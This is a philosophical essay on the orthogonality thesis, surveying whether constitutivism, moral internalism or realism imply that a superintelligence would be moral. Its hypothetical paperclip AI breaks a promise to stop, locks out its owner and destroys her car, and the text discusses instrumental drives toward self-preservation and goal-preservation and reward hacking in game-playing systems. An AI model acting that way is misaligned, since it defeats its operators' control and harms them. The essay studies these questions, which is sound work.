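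Constitutivists have their own reasons for separating whether a norm applies to an agent from whether the agent follows it. They want to say that people can act badly, so they must allow that an agent can violate the norms of agency to some extent. But if a superintelligent agent can violate the norm, the norm can apply to it without settling what it will do. A constitutivist could reply that anything which violated the norm badly enough would not be an agent, but then the second step is in doubt again. An explanation of why norms have authority, such as Smith's or Paakkunainen's, therefore does not predict how machines will behave, and could be correct even if they all ignored those norms.

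Moral internalism might seem to close this gap. Strong internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers an argument from this view by Olle Häggström. The argument is that if there are knowable objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if strong internalism is true, they would motivate it. Both premises have support among metaethicists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism, though he adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

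He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral knowledge will affect people. Internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but is never moved by her own conclusions. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, a strong internalist would likewise conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting."

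*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This would follow if any sufficiently intelligent system grasped those truths. But if being motivated by moral truths is part of grasping them, skill at prediction and planning may not be enough to grasp them, and one would need a separate argument that such skill produces the motivation.

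### Testing for a drive

We could predict agents' behaviour only from a claim about what actually motivates them. Velleman makes such a claim when he says that agents have a drive for self-understanding. If every capable system had this drive, each would tend to prefer actions that made sense given its picture of itself.

Researchers could look for this tendency without settling whether it gives anyone reasons. They might train two copies of a system with the same rewards, tell one that it is cautious and the other that it is bold, and give both choices in which caution and boldness earn equal rewards. Velleman's claim suggests that the copies would choose differently. But the copies might also do so just because they had learned from human writing, in which cautious people mostly behave cautiously, so researchers would have to test systems trained in other ways.

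Even if all capable artificial systems turned out to have a drive to understand themselves, this would not answer Enoch's objection. It might not make the systems any safer either, since one that aimed only to make paperclips could find its own behaviour very easy to understand. If systems were found to lack the drive, Velleman could say that they were not agents, but he would then have no prediction about capable systems in general.

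### A system that pursues only paperclips

Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI system in charge of her factory. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it is a superb planner. It has promised her to stop at noon. At noon it calculates that it can make more paperclips if it locks her out and melts down her car.

For Dreier, this is an excellent agent because it takes the means to its end, which is all his instrumental rule requires. It has a reason to lock the owner out, but it has a reason to keep its promise only if its reputation might affect the supply of wire.

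Velleman would have to say that the system is not an agent, because it has no drive to understand itself. It is a shmagent in his sense, but the owner is still locked out. If the engineers added the drive, the system would become an agent with two aims, but those aims might rarely conflict, because melting down the car makes sense to something that thinks of itself as a maker of paperclips.

Smith could count it as an agent because it acts on beliefs and final desires, but it would be a bad one. Its ideal counterpart would want to help other people have the capacities of agents and not to interfere with their use of those capacities, so it has a reason to let the owner back in. But a bad agent can exist, just as a house with a leaking roof can.

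The system already has reason to protect its knowledge, because it would make fewer paperclips without that knowledge. Bostrom generalises this point in his instrumental convergence thesis. Systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals. Smith argues that a coherent agent would want to protect its knowledge for its own sake, so he might hope that the system's incoherence would trouble it. But the system can look after itself without that final desire, and it will look after other people only while they are useful.

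In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Davis examines a form of constitutivism with the same two requirements as Smith's and argues that not interfering with other people's capacities is more important than helping people have them. If he is right, locking the owner out is a worse fault than failing to teach her engineering. This ranking would also matter to anyone who tried to build Smith's ideal agent, because a machine that put helping first might override people's choices to improve their abilities.

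Korsgaard would ask what principle the system acts on. "Break a promise whenever this yields more paperclips" could hardly be a law for everyone, so at best the system is acting badly. If it never considers whether to pursue its goal, she may deny that it is acting at all. Even then, the people it could harm would still need to know what it will do.

A robust realist will say that the promise counts in favour of stopping, whatever the system wants and whether or not it is an agent in Korsgaard's sense. It doesn't follow that this fact will affect what the system does. The system might even know the fact and carry on. *Against Coercion* argues, more optimistically, that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But if moral agents can break moral laws, as the paper also holds, the argument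 needs a further premise to show that the AI won't break them.

These philosophers disagree about whether the system is an agent and about what it has reason to do. None of their theories implies that it cannot exist.

### Armstrong's case for orthogonality

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sets the metaethical dispute aside. He wants to know which motivations people could code into a machine, and he does not think experiments can settle disputes about moral realism. He mentions Kornai's use of Gewirth as one of the arguments that make the thesis worth defending. His version, slightly weaker than the original, claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

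Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues whatever reward signal a designer gives it. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine an agent with similar powers trying to design a real machine that shared its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goals, this agent would fail. They also have to say that a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years could not build an efficient machine with such a goal, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

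A constitutivist can agree that the society would succeed in building the machine and deny only that the machine would be a fully rational agent. If she says instead that the society would fail, she has to explain why. Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same practical questions, so it is hard to see why it would answer them less well.

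Perhaps the difference is that the people know what the paperclips are for. The machine might be able to keep its goal only by never examining it, and that might make it worse at thinking in general. Yudkowsky accepts that such a defect would refute what he calls the strong form of the thesis, that an intelligent paperclip maker need not be twisted or inefficient in any way, but he sees no sign of one. Researchers have formal models of agents that reason about and modify themselves, and these models place no restrictions on the agent's goal. But they need impractical amounts of computing power, so some doubt remains about machines that people could actually build.

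Dung looks for evidence in how people train AI systems. In standard reinforcement learning, designers specify almost any reward they like, and the system learns to collect it. Systems that play video games often find unintended ways to score, and may go round in circles indefinitely if that earns points. In these systems, skill at collecting the reward seems to be independent of what the reward is for. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to handle complex tasks across the real world, and whether his reasoning extends to systems that learn in other ways.

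### The case for a constraint

The better arguments for a constraint start from how capable systems think and learn. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) attacks what he calls the finality argument. On this argument, a rational agent will never choose to change its final goal, because it judges every option by its present goal, and changing that goal would usually make it harder to achieve. Yudkowsky's illustration is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die.

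Totschnig objects that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. In an example he borrows from Steve Petersen, a superintelligence has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, so the bent wires it goes on making may no longer be paperclips. A system that decided they were not might leave most of the universe alone. Defining the goal in technical terms wouldn't solve the problem, because science changes too. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to decide what to do.

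This is a good reason to expect surprises, but they need not be moral ones. For example, the system might decide that a paperclip is any piece of bent wire. Totschnig's second, more ambitious objection is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that it found valid. He expects it to change its original goal whether values turn out to come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from its own will. He concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of keeping a superintelligence under human control are unfounded.

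The second objection faces the problem that a norm can apply to a system without motivating it. A system could understand that people expect goals to have some justification, and that nothing justifies maximising paperclips, without caring about justification. Yudkowsky suggests that when such a system considers rewriting itself, it may consider only how many paperclips would result. Dung responds similarly to the claim, which he attributes to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goals. He points out that it might have this ability but no motive to use it.

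Totschnig is more convincing when he says that defenders of the finality argument imagine future AI as similar to present-day programs, with a fixed, precisely specified goal. People sometimes reorient their lives, and a system with several loosely defined goals might do the same. Bostrom himself lists cases in which even a system with a clear goal would have reason to change it. For instance, if others could inspect its goals, it might make keeping its word a final goal so that they would trust it. The paperclip system could become sincerely reliable in this way, but it would do so to make more paperclips, and only if it expected people to check its goals.

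Dung also quotes Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. If they do, moral responsiveness could be "a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence", and hard to remove without damaging their other abilities. Railton does not claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, so his suggestion is strictly consistent with the orthogonality thesis. But if he is right, such a system is less likely, and people worried about AI most want to know how likely it is.

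Some recent evidence fits this suggestion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and are therefore much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals. It also accepts that a system's goals may generalise badly in unfamiliar situations. Dung would add that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. That is true, but a system that learns what people mean and habitually acts on it has more than moral understanding.

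*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but a machine need not have evolved. Survival is also not a moral goal, and the paperclip system has an interest in surviving too.

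Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, give the best practical reason for hoping that the argument from agency can be made to work. They argue that as artificial systems develop, "their alignment may fade, but their rationality can only increase", because less rational systems will lose out. A safeguard based on rationality would therefore become stronger as the systems became more powerful, while one based on training might weaken. But they recognise that a machine might contain both a part that reasons deductively and a part that pursues its drives, and it is an open question which part would control the machine. They propose to test different designs in a closed environment where the system can only prove theorems.

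A machine that followed Gewirth's principle would also have to recognise human beings as agents. Kornai worried about this in 2014, since people have often denied the rights of others by declaring them less than human. He hoped that more rational machines would restrain the rest, but he lacked the further theorem he needed to show that respecting the principle gave them an advantage.

Dung says a successful objection to orthogonality would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities depend on having particular final goals. Researchers might find, for example, that systems which care nothing for other people's interests never become good at long-term planning, however much training they receive. Both constitutivists and robust realists could welcome this discovery, because it would be about how minds work and not about why norms have authority.
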